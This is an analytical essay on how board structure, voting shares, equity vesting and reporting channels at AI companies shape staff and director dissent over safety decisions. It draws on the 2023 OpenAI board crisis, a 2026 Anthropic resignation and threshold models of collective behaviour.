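# How the organisation of AI companies makes leaders and staff split or close ranks over safety decisions

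## What counts as a split, and what counts as closing ranks

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and many of the people who work there believe that these systems could do great harm. When such a company has to decide whether to release a model, pause its training or accept a government's demand, its directors, executives and employees may split or close ranks. In November 2023, nearly all the staff of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, demanded the return of Sam Altman, the chief executive whom the board had just dismissed (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). In September 2026, according to Fortune (2026), three safety researchers at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publicly backed the warning of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned over the dangers of AI.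 The question here is how far a company's organisation (who sits on its board, who holds the votes, how it pays people and where they can take a concern) explains such differences.

A *safety-relevant decision* is one that changes the risk a company's AI poses, such as a release, a pause, a safety rule or a military use. Dismissing a chief executive also counts if the directors have stopped trusting what he tells them, because a board can supervise very little without reliable information. A *split* occurs when executives, directors or staff openly break with management's existing course on such a decision, by voting, objecting, disclosing or leaving. Executives and staff *close ranks* when they act as a bloc against a board, critic or government that tries to change that course. By these definitions, the directors who removed Altman in November 2023 split, and the employees who wanted him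 back closed ranks, even though the board was legally the superior body.

Because a split must be open, an engineer who argues against a release in a meeting and then accepts the outcome has not split. The Anthropic researchers of September 2026 are harder to classify. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Hubinger confirmed that he and his colleagues believe AI could kill everyone, put the probability above 10% within a decade, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for systems far beyond human ability. He did not repeat Coxon's charge that the company acts irresponsibly, and he kept his job. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, then said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according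 to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026).

The disagreement between Coxon and Amodei still counts as a split here, because both men acknowledged the danger but disagreed about what to do. Coxon left the industry, while Amodei published a plan under which Anthropic keeps building AI. Hubinger and the others are milder cases, because they voiced a serious criticism in public and stayed.

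### Cohesion and direction

Cohesion is how many of a company's people act together. Direction is whether its leadership ends the episode more or less cautious than before. Both united and divided companies have moved in each direction, so neither unity nor division alone shows whether a company is healthy.

| | Towards more caution | Towards less caution |
|---|---|---|
| **United** | July 2026: executives and staff of rival companies sign "Pacing the Frontier", a call for the means to slow AI development | November 2023: OpenAI's staff demand their chief executive back, he returns, and a new board takes over |
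| **Divided** | September 2026: Coxon leaves Anthropic, colleagues back his warning, and the chief executive largely agrees | November 2026: researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic call for a pause in training, and management presses on |

All of these placements are open to dispute. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" included Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, according to Insider.gr's *Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους*. They also included 394 OpenAI employees, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. This was broad agreement, but it doesn't count as closing ranks because the signatories had no opponent to unite against. Signing also committed them to fairly little, since they asked for the option of gaining time and stressed the competitive pressure on any company that acted alone.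 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, concluded that Anthropic will not slow down by itself.

The OpenAI case sits in the right-hand column because it weakened a body that could overrule management. The directors' stated complaint was about Altman's candour, and they cited no particular model or hazard. But *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) notes that the employees who signed the letter rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast for safety. A signatory could sincerely have thought that the company's collapse would leave the world less safe.

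Since Coxon's resignation, Anthropic has committed itself to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. It is not known whether the resignation contributed to that commitment. The evidence for the fourth cell comes from anonymous sources. According to their account, summarised in Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, some researchers wanted to pause the training of ever more powerful models, while managers concentrated on keeping their competitive position.

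### What each group can do alone

The board holds formal power. Fan and Nguyen explain that directors of start-ups hire and fire senior management, approve budgets and pay, and advise on large strategic choices. A single director can do little more than vote, ask questions and resign, because dismissing a senior manager takes a majority. A chief executive can postpone a release in an afternoon without a vote, and has a large say in what the directors are told.

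Safety staff test models and study how they fail. Korbak and colleagues, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, say such staff see the risks before anyone else. Alone, safety staff can object, report or resign, but they cannot stop a release unless the company's rules give them a veto. Engineers and product staff usually know less about the hazards, and one of them leaving changes little. They have power when many of them act together, because no company can replace seven hundred specialists in a week.

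Investors in a young company typically buy preferred shares, which give them board seats and a veto over some corporate actions. Large technology firms that supply money or computing power can also apply pressure in other ways. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff could credibly threaten to resign partly because, as they wrote in their letter, Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for all of them.

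At some companies, a separate body chooses some or all of the directors. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints OpenAI's board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of Anthropic's. Neither body runs its company day to day. NDTV Profit pointed out in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly and would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him.

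Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that overseers of this kind can do what their founders hope, for two reasons. First, whoever controls the capital, computing power or expertise that a start-up needs has informal control over it, so even a perfectly public-spirited overseer may give way if the company would otherwise fail. Second, outsiders know less than founders do, so they may miss a danger they would have acted on. If Weiss is right, we can tell fairly well from an organisation chart who is able to start a confrontation, but we can't reliably predict who will win it.

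### Duties, shares and pay

Directors owe *fiduciary duties*, which require them to inform themselves, act in good faith and put the interests of the company and its stockholders above their own. Weiss considers it largely overstated that these duties force the directors of an ordinary company to choose profit over safety, as many people fear. In Delaware, where most American start-ups register, directors may spend money on safety as long as they can plausibly justify it as good for the company's long-term value, and judges rarely second-guess them. A board that turns down a safety measure has therefore usually done so by choice, not because the law required it.

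A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both now take this form. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, states that the company's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and that directors must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Directors may put safety first but don't have to. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, so employees without stock cannot. The stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

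The size of someone's stake in an AI company is a poor guide to how much control they have. An ordinary share combines a claim on the company's value with a vote, but lawyers can separate the two by creating different *classes* of share. A *supervoting share* carries far more votes relative to its economic value than an ordinary share does. Anthropic's seven co-founders, for example, hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters and no claim on profits. Holders of Class A shares, which the public can buy, together have the other 49.9%, according to *Anthropic IPO* in Financial Express. Other classes give employees a vote on only a few matters and give some business partners no general vote.

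AI companies also pay their staff partly in shares or rights to shares, known as equity. Employees come to own this equity on a schedule, called *vesting*, and lose any unvested part when they leave. Coxon left Anthropic after four months with no equity, because the first equity vests after six, as he said in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

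Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because they have no public market. Staff can sell some of them to investors in an organised sale called a *tender offer*. Some Anthropic employees had privately sold part of their holdings before the company went public, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. A stock-market listing makes selling easier, but seldom immediately. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), most existing holders had agreed not to sell for up to 180 days when Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, while employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

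These arrangements affect dissent at different times. Employees who leave before their shares vest lose the unvested shares. Those who leave after vesting keep their shares, but until they sell them, they lose money if public criticism lowers the shares' value. A *non-disparagement clause*, a contract term that forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company, can keep employees silent after they leave.

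### The evidence and its gaps

Company filings are the most reliable source on formal power, because a false statement about voting rights exposes a company to legal action. They are less reliable on attitudes, because lawyers draft them to protect the company while it sells shares. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A filing can also record a power, such as the trust's power to remove directors, without showing how hard it would be to use.

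Court testimony can reveal conversations that nobody wrote down, and witnesses give it under oath. But they answer the questions that lawyers choose to ask, often years later and with a stake in the verdict. Contracts record exact wording, but a harsh exit agreement proves only that a company could have silenced someone. The company may never have enforced the agreement, and other employees may have signed something milder.

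Even the signatures on an open letter can be hard to count exactly. For the OpenAI letter, The Irish Times gave 747 signatures out of 770 employees, while Fan and Nguyen give nearly 670 out of 700. The letter gathered names over the course of a day, which may explain the different signature counts but hardly the different staff totals. The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not confirm that every signatory worked at OpenAI. On either count, about 96% or 97% of staff signed, so signing was nearly unanimous. But a signature doesn't show whether someone signed out of loyalty to Altman, fear for their shares, dislike of the board's methods or pressure from colleagues.

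Anonymous reporting is sometimes the only early source, and it can be right. In August 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) relied on two unnamed people for the news about the founders' votes, and the October filing confirmed it. Anyone could check that claim once the document was public, but claims about the mood of a workforce are much harder to verify. The news site Axios spoke to more than two dozen sources for its November 2026 report on disagreement at OpenAI and Anthropic, but people who are willing to talk to a journalist may not resemble their colleagues. Retellings can also differ on what the disagreement was about. Mint's summary described a quarrel over whether to go on developing the most advanced models, whereas The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*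 (2026) presented it in the headline as a worry about releasing them.

Headlines can also make a division look more clear-cut than it was. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers as leading a revolt at their companies. But by then Amodei had signed "Pacing the Frontier" and agreed with much of what Coxon said, so he was an unlikely target for a revolt.

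People who have left know the company at first hand and can often speak more freely, but they also have a case to make. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reported their fear of a "chilling" effect. The three are well placed to describe how people worked before the dismissals, but they are outsiders to what their colleagues felt afterwards, and they were contesting the dismissals at the time. Coxon's account is harder to dismiss as self-interested, since he no longer stood to gain from a high valuation of Anthropic, but he had seen only four months of the company.

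The largest gap in the public record is disagreements that stay internal. Suppose a company has forty serious disputes over releases in a year and settles thirty-eight internally, some by delaying the release. Outsiders hear only of the other two, both of which ended in a resignation, and may conclude that objecting is useless. If nobody at another company dares to object, outsiders hear of no disputes there, and that company looks more harmonious than the first.

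Pay and contracts also affect which cases become known. Axios observed that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. The known cases may therefore over-represent people who could afford to leave. There are also few of them. By Fortune's count, Coxon's resignation was at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement at the leading AI companies since 2023. With so few cases, selected in this way, we cannot rank companies by how well they handle dissent by counting public splits. It is more useful to examine each case for what the person stood to lose by speaking and who had the power to act on what they said.

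## How individual decisions to speak add up

What an employee risks by objecting depends partly on how many colleagues object too. Two companies with nearly identical staff can therefore end up with hardly anyone objecting at one and almost everyone objecting at the other. The theories that explain this best come from work in economics and sociology on failing railways, riots and revolutions.

### Leaving, objecting and staying

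In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes them put off leaving and gives them a reason to complain first. A researcher who thinks her AI company has begun to cut corners on testing can similarly take a job elsewhere, object, or carry on and hope that things improve.

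Exit and voice can interfere with each other. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who minded most about the service, and would have complained loudest, moved their goods to the road. Because the state covered its losses, the railway could survive without their money, and it no longer had to listen to their complaints. Similarly, a safety researcher at an AI company whom any rival would hire may leave rather than take on a long internal fight. If she does, the colleagues who remain are the ones who minded less or had fewer offers, so the company looks more united but has lost one of its best objectors.

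Yet the possibility of leaving also gives many complaints their force. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats leaving as a loss to both sides that leaders can prevent by changing their policy. Members who have a voice in setting policy get a share of what both sides gain when nobody leaves. So people whose departure would not hurt the leaders have little to bargain with. Ten safety researchers whom managers regard as an obstacle may not get a hearing, however good their arguments are, whereas ten engineers who keep a training run going can expect one.

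So more outside offers could produce more objections or fewer. Beard, Macher and Mayo's *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior* similarly finds that the relationship between customer complaints and the structure of an industry is ambiguous in theory. Their data on complaints about local telephone service gave Hirschman considerable support. But an employee can lose her job by objecting, while a telephone customer risks almost nothing by complaining.

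### When speaking is worth the risk

Suppose an employee wants her company to delay a release. She will speak if

p × B > q × L

Here B is what the delay is worth to her, p is the probability that speaking causes the delay, q is the probability that the company dismisses her for speaking, and L is what she would lose if dismissed. The left side is her expected benefit and the right side is her expected loss. As more colleagues speak, q falls, because a company cannot replace five hundred people as easily as one.

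Suppose she has $2 million of unvested equity and would lose all of it if dismissed. Suppose also that the risk of dismissal is 50% if she speaks alone and 1% if she is one of 500 signatories. Her expected loss is then $1 million if she speaks alone and $20,000 if she signs with the others. If the left side of the condition is $50,000, she would sign with the others but not speak alone, although her opinion of the release is the same in both cases.

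She breaks even at a 2.5% risk of dismissal, since 2.5% of $2 million is $50,000. Her *threshold* is the number of colleagues who must speak before the risk falls that far. A colleague who holds the same opinion but has only $200,000 of unvested equity breaks even at a 25% risk, so that colleague will speak much earlier.

Strictly, p is the extra chance of success that one person's own signature adds, and the five-hundredth signature adds very little. If the company delays the release, everyone who wanted a delay gets one, including those who never signed, so a purely calculating employee would leave even the small risk to others. Mancur Olson and Gordon Tullock raised the same problem about uprisings, and *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) reviews fifty years of work on this "paradox of revolution". The example above holds only if people also get something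 out of signing itself, such as the respect of colleagues or the relief of having acted on a belief. Most of the $50,000 probably has to represent these personal benefits.

### One objector or a hundred

The sociologist Mark Granovetter adapted the idea of a threshold from Thomas Schelling's models of residential segregation, in which people leave a neighbourhood once enough others of their own race have left. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have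 joined.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but everybody else is waiting for at least two others, so nothing more happens. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the original case and one demented troublemaker in the changed one. If these were two AI companies and the act were signing a protest, we would read about a staff revolt at one and a lone malcontent at the other, though 99 of the 100 employees have the same thresholds at both.

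Let F(x) be the share of staff whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r has spoken by today, the share that has spoken by tomorrow is F(r), and the process stops when F(r) = r. For example, if 10% have spoken and 15% have thresholds of 10% or less, the share that has spoken rises to 15% tomorrow. If only 10% have thresholds that low, no one else speaks.

Because everything depends on who is willing to go early, averages tell us little. Granovetter took 100 people with an average threshold of 25 and varied only how widely individuals differed, using the bell-shaped normal distribution. As long as the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, stayed below about 12.2, no more than about six people joined. Just above that value, nearly all 100 did. When people are alike, almost everyone waits for about a quarter of the others and almost nobody starts. A wider spread puts a few more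 people at the low end, and they set off the rest. (If the spread grows very large, the total falls back towards 50, because more people will never join at all.)

This makes Hirschman's point about easy exit more serious. The first researchers to leave are often those who would have spoken early. If the person with threshold 1 takes another job, only one of the remaining 99 people objects. A public resignation might make up for this by counting as speaking out, but a quiet one does not.

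Chance also affects how many people act. Suppose that thresholds in a large population run evenly from 0% to 99%, and that we pick 100 people from it at random. Granovetter calculated a 37% chance that the group contains nobody willing to go first, and a 14% chance that it contains exactly one such person but nobody willing to go second. In about half of such groups, then, at most one person acts. Staff at the same company could protest en masse over one decision and stay silent over the next just because different people were involved.

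Friendships can also change whether someone joins. Suppose 48 people in a group of 100 have joined, and someone with a threshold of 50% is deciding whether to follow. He knows 20 of the 100, and 15 of those have joined. If he gives friends twice the weight of strangers, he counts 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. However, the simulations that Granovetter reported do not support the conclusion that close-knit staff always mobilise more easily. When friends counted for more, the original group, in which all 100 had joined, most often produced a single rioter, because the chain from each person to the next is so easy to break. The altered group rarely got beyond five or ten rioters.

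### Views that people keep to themselves

In Granovetter's model, people react to what others visibly do. The economist Timur Kuran added that what people show in public may differ from what they want, which he called *preference falsification*. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition looks weak. A government can therefore appear unshakeable and still lose its support after a trivial event makes the opposition look slightly larger. Afterwards the collapse seems inevitable, because it exposes the hidden conflicts. The fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments later in 1989 surprised both their leaders and their opponents.

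In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran said that people do not like hiding their views, and that some find it harder than others. This is another reason why thresholds can differ between colleagues with the same pay and the same opinion.

Managers can misread silence as easily as anyone else. A chief executive who hears no objections to a release cannot tell whether staff agree with it or are each waiting for someone else to object.

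### How a company's structure changes the calculation

Equity can lead staff to stay silent or to protest almost unanimously. In the example above, $2 million kept an employee quiet because speaking put it at risk. Suppose instead that the board takes a step that staff expect to ruin the company. The $2 million is now part of what she gains if the protest succeeds. If her signature raises the chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points, signing is worth $2,000 to her. If managers also want the step reversed, they are unlikely to dismiss people for signing, so she risks almost nothing. Most of her colleagues also hold equity, so their thresholds fall at the same time. We should therefore expect staff to unite more readily against an overseer who threatens the company's value than against managers who are increasing it. The letter from OpenAI's staff in November 2023 fits this pattern,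 but it also fits other explanations.

Voting rights affect p, the chance that an objection succeeds, which is higher if the objection reaches a body that can overrule management and is willing to. If managers control the votes, staff have to persuade them or make it expensive to lose staff. Many people will not take even a small risk for an objection they think is hopeless, so if nobody expects an overseer to act, staff may be as unlikely to object as they would be with no overseer.

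A job offer lowers L, because a dismissed employee has somewhere to go. An offer to one researcher makes it easy for her to leave, which has the effect Hirschman described. But if the whole staff gets offers at once, they can threaten to leave together, without anyone having to leave colleagues behind.

Rules about communication change what people know of each other's views. A confidential reporting channel makes it easier to raise a concern, but it also hides how many people have raised one. Ten employees can report the same fault, each believing she is the only one. Granovetter calls this problem *pluralistic ignorance*. Enough people may already have acted to pass many others' thresholds, but those others don't act because they don't know this.

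Organisers of a letter can get round this by collecting names privately and promising to publish them only when there are, say, 50. In the group where one changed threshold left a single objector, the 50 people with thresholds of 49 or less can now sign safely, because at least 49 other names will appear beside theirs. Once the letter is public, the person with threshold 50 joins, then the person with threshold 51, and so on until all 100 have signed, even though their opinions and equity are the same as before. A private group chat, like those that staff of rival companies used in 2026, can serve the same purpose if its members trust each other.

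### Why signatures do not measure belief

Suppose that 40 of the 100 employees in Granovetter's first group agree with a letter, and that they have the thresholds from 0 to 39. The other 60 have no view, but each signs once enough colleagues have signed to make holding out uncomfortable. All 100 end up signing. If the person with threshold 1 had needed two earlier signatures instead of one, only one person would have signed, even though the same 40 agreed with the letter.

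Refusing to sign also becomes more conspicuous as the list of names grows. It is unremarkable when ten people out of 700 have signed, but when 650 have, some of the remaining 50 may worry about what their managers and friends will think. Preference falsification then favours the protest, because people who privately side with the board keep that to themselves.

Granovetter took a real example from the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys. Most of the boys did not think it right to steal cars and did not particularly want to, but they stole them anyway because none could admit this without losing status in the group. Someone who only counted thefts, without interviewing the boys, would have missed their reluctance. Similarly, a near-unanimous letter is good evidence that staff were willing to sign under the conditions of that day, but much weaker evidence of what they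 thought about safety.

### Limits of the model

In the invented figures, lost equity is the main deterrent to speaking, which may give it too much weight. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees and found that most had at some time kept a concern from a supervisor. Their most common reason was fear that others would think badly of them, which would damage relationships they valued. The sample is small and comes from outside the AI industry, but people can have this fear whether or not they hold valuable unvested shares. Better financial terms for dissenters would therefore do little to reduce it.

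Someone who believes that a system could kill everyone may be willing to lose any amount of equity to stop it. Her threshold is then zero, meaning that she would speak even if nobody else had. Coxon, who left Anthropic before any of his equity vested, may have been in this position. Granovetter accepted that his model is of little interest when most thresholds are 0% or 100%, because people are then not responding to one another. But moral conviction alone doesn't determine what someone will do. Hubinger also thinks the danger is grave, and he stayed. Someone who believes she can reduce the risk more from inside has a reason to stay even if she would happily give up the money.

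Personal loyalty causes a similar problem. An employee who owes her career to a chief executive may sign for him at once and never sign against him, however many colleagues have signed. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* criticises Hirschman for treating loyalty almost entirely as a restraint on leaving and complaining. When staff rally to a leader, loyalty makes them act. The entry also objects that his scheme leaves out other behaviour. In a company, for example, an unhappy employee might ask to move to another team, or stay and do less work.

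It can also be hard to tell a chain reaction from many people reacting separately to the same event. Granovetter cites Max Weber's example of people in the street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. If five hundred employees heard of a dismissal on the same evening and each signed out of anger, the list of names would look much the same as if they had watched each other sign. The order in which they signed would help to show which had happened. David Dozier tried something similar with data on when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. He used 18 villages to work out what kinds of women adopted early, then predicted the results in the other five. His threshold model did worse than standard methods when the women's characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and far better when they explained more. Even the better results should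 be treated with caution, because he could not have measured some of those characteristics in advance.

Finally, a person's threshold depends on the situation. An employee who was among the first to demand a chief executive's return might want hundreds of colleagues to sign before she asked the same man to delay a product.

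## Boards: the OpenAI dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, and they announced his dismissal on 17 November 2023. Within five days they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board.

For more than two years the public knew these events mainly from unnamed sources. In the spring of 2026 many of the people involved described them under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. Musk had sued Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business that enriched its insiders. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The suit was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman. But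 the testimony is the best source so far on what the directors knew and expected.

### Six directors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 its leaders created a for-profit company under it to raise money from investors, and left the nonprofit's board in charge. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, an analysis written during the crisis, the directors could halt the company's work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most tasks.

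In March 2023 Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left the board, and other directors left around that time, leaving six. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, according to his sworn testimony of October 2025, which the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces in part. He had made no plans because removal was not feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman. The departures made it feasible, but the board's new balance was fragile. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever thought this close to inappropriate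 for a director, discussed it with Altman, and at one point supported her leaving. If an ally of Altman had then taken her seat, a vote on his removal would have tied three to three.

### The evidence against Altman

The complaints came from Altman's own executives. In September 2022 Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, wrote a list of criticisms that she apparently shared with Altman. One was that constant panic about projects and people was causing chaos. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes this list and many of the other trial exhibits. A year later Murati was passing screenshots to Sutskever, who was telling the independent directors about his own doubts. One of the directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for supporting evidence.

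The result was a 52-page memo. On its first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he believed Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them. He sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

One episode in Sutskever's memo directly concerned safety. OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group, reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever had included her account, which concerned GPT-4 Turbo, in his memo. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him two years later, he conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review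 or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had not asked Jason Kwon, the company lawyer whose opinion was in dispute, or spoken to several other people named in the memo. He said that this hadn't occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati.

The memo relied on fewer sources than its length suggests, since most of the screenshots, and perhaps all of them, came from one executive. But the independent directors also had their own experiences to rely on. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that Toner told the court she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She said this didn't surprise her because she was used to the board being poorly informed. According to Field, the directors were also concerned about what Altman had said, or left unsaid, about his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund.

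### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever, the smallest possible majority of the six-member board, signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. The next day the board announced, without giving examples, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities. It also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company in protest.

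Employees soon heard several explanations. Sutskever told a staff meeting that the removal had been necessary to ensure that OpenAI built AGI that benefits everyone, which some employees took to mean that the company was moving too fast. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance, finances or safety and that communication between Altman and the board had broken down. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley testified that she and other directors were meanwhile hearing that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". Her account was second-hand, so it is weak evidence of the exact words.

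At a meeting with the board, the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled that Toner replied, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity could reasonably prefer no OpenAI to a dangerous one, and Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with Toner. But he did not think those circumstances had arisen, and the directors had not told the executives of any danger that would justify losing the company.

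That weekend the directors also spoke to Dario and Daniela Amodei, who lead Anthropic, about a merger in which Anthropic would lead OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered the other directors being much more supportive. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Murati, whom the board had chosen to run the company, was by then working to bring Altman back. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning the two exchanged 78 text messages. When he asked how things were going, she answered, "Sam this is very bad." On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Shear then also denied that the board had dismissed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. The same day Microsoft, which had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI, committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any colleagues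 who wanted to join them in a new research subsidiary.

On Monday the staff letter spread through the company. Its signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Murati's name appeared first. Platformer reported that more than 95% of employees had signed by mid-afternoon. The Irish Times reported 747 signatures by the end of the day, and Field reports more than 750 within days.

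Sutskever signed too, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Staff had pressed him all weekend to change sides, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times for the article in The Irish Times. He gave a different reason in court, where Hemmadi (2026), in *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*, quotes him as saying that otherwise "the company would be destroyed". With Altman and Brockman off the board, four directors remained, so the other three could still outvote him. But he was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, and he was now asking for Altman's return after writing the main document against him.

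On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers took the third seat. Microsoft received the right to send a non-voting observer. In their messages to the company, published as *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman said that OpenAI hadn't lost a single employee and Taylor promised an independent review.

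### What the law firm found

The departing directors had demanded that review as a condition of leaving, according to *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an interview with a journalist who investigated Altman for The New Yorker. Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report.

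According to the summary, the lawyers concluded that trust between the board and Altman had broken down, and that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons. They found that the decision had not arisen from worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The directors had expected it to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI. They had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond. The lawyers also concluded that the board had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not oblige it to.

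Much of this fits the later testimony. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience in board matters. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. The conclusion about Altman's conduct is harder to assess because outsiders cannot read the evidence behind it. In addition, the two directors who supervised the review got their seats through the agreement that brought Altman back, though Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

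### The directors' case and Altman's

McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She described repeated crises caused by Altman's behaviour and a culture in which others had begun to copy his dishonesty. She thought the nonprofit's structure could resist pressure from investors only if management kept the board informed, and she expected the stakes for safety to rise. Toner likewise told the court that the directors had acted on a pattern of behaviour, including resistance to oversight, rather than any single cause. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports her account alongside Altman's reply.

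Shortly after the dismissal, Toner said that it was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety (Fortune, 2023). This agrees with WilmerHale's finding, but the dispute is still relevant to safety. If a chief executive falsely says that a model needs no review, and the model turns out to be harmless, the directors still know that they could miss a dangerous model in the same way. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, argued that a nonprofit's board cannot accept such conduct even if the model proves safe. He assumed the facts as Musk's side presented them, and Sutskever could not confirm the central one.

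Altman denied that he was dishonest. He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said that it took him completely by surprise and that the board offered little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026). Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, testified that he never got clarity about the alleged lack of candour either. He called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. In April 2026 Altman conceded that he had made mistakes, including avoiding conflict during the dispute with the board, according to AI Directory.

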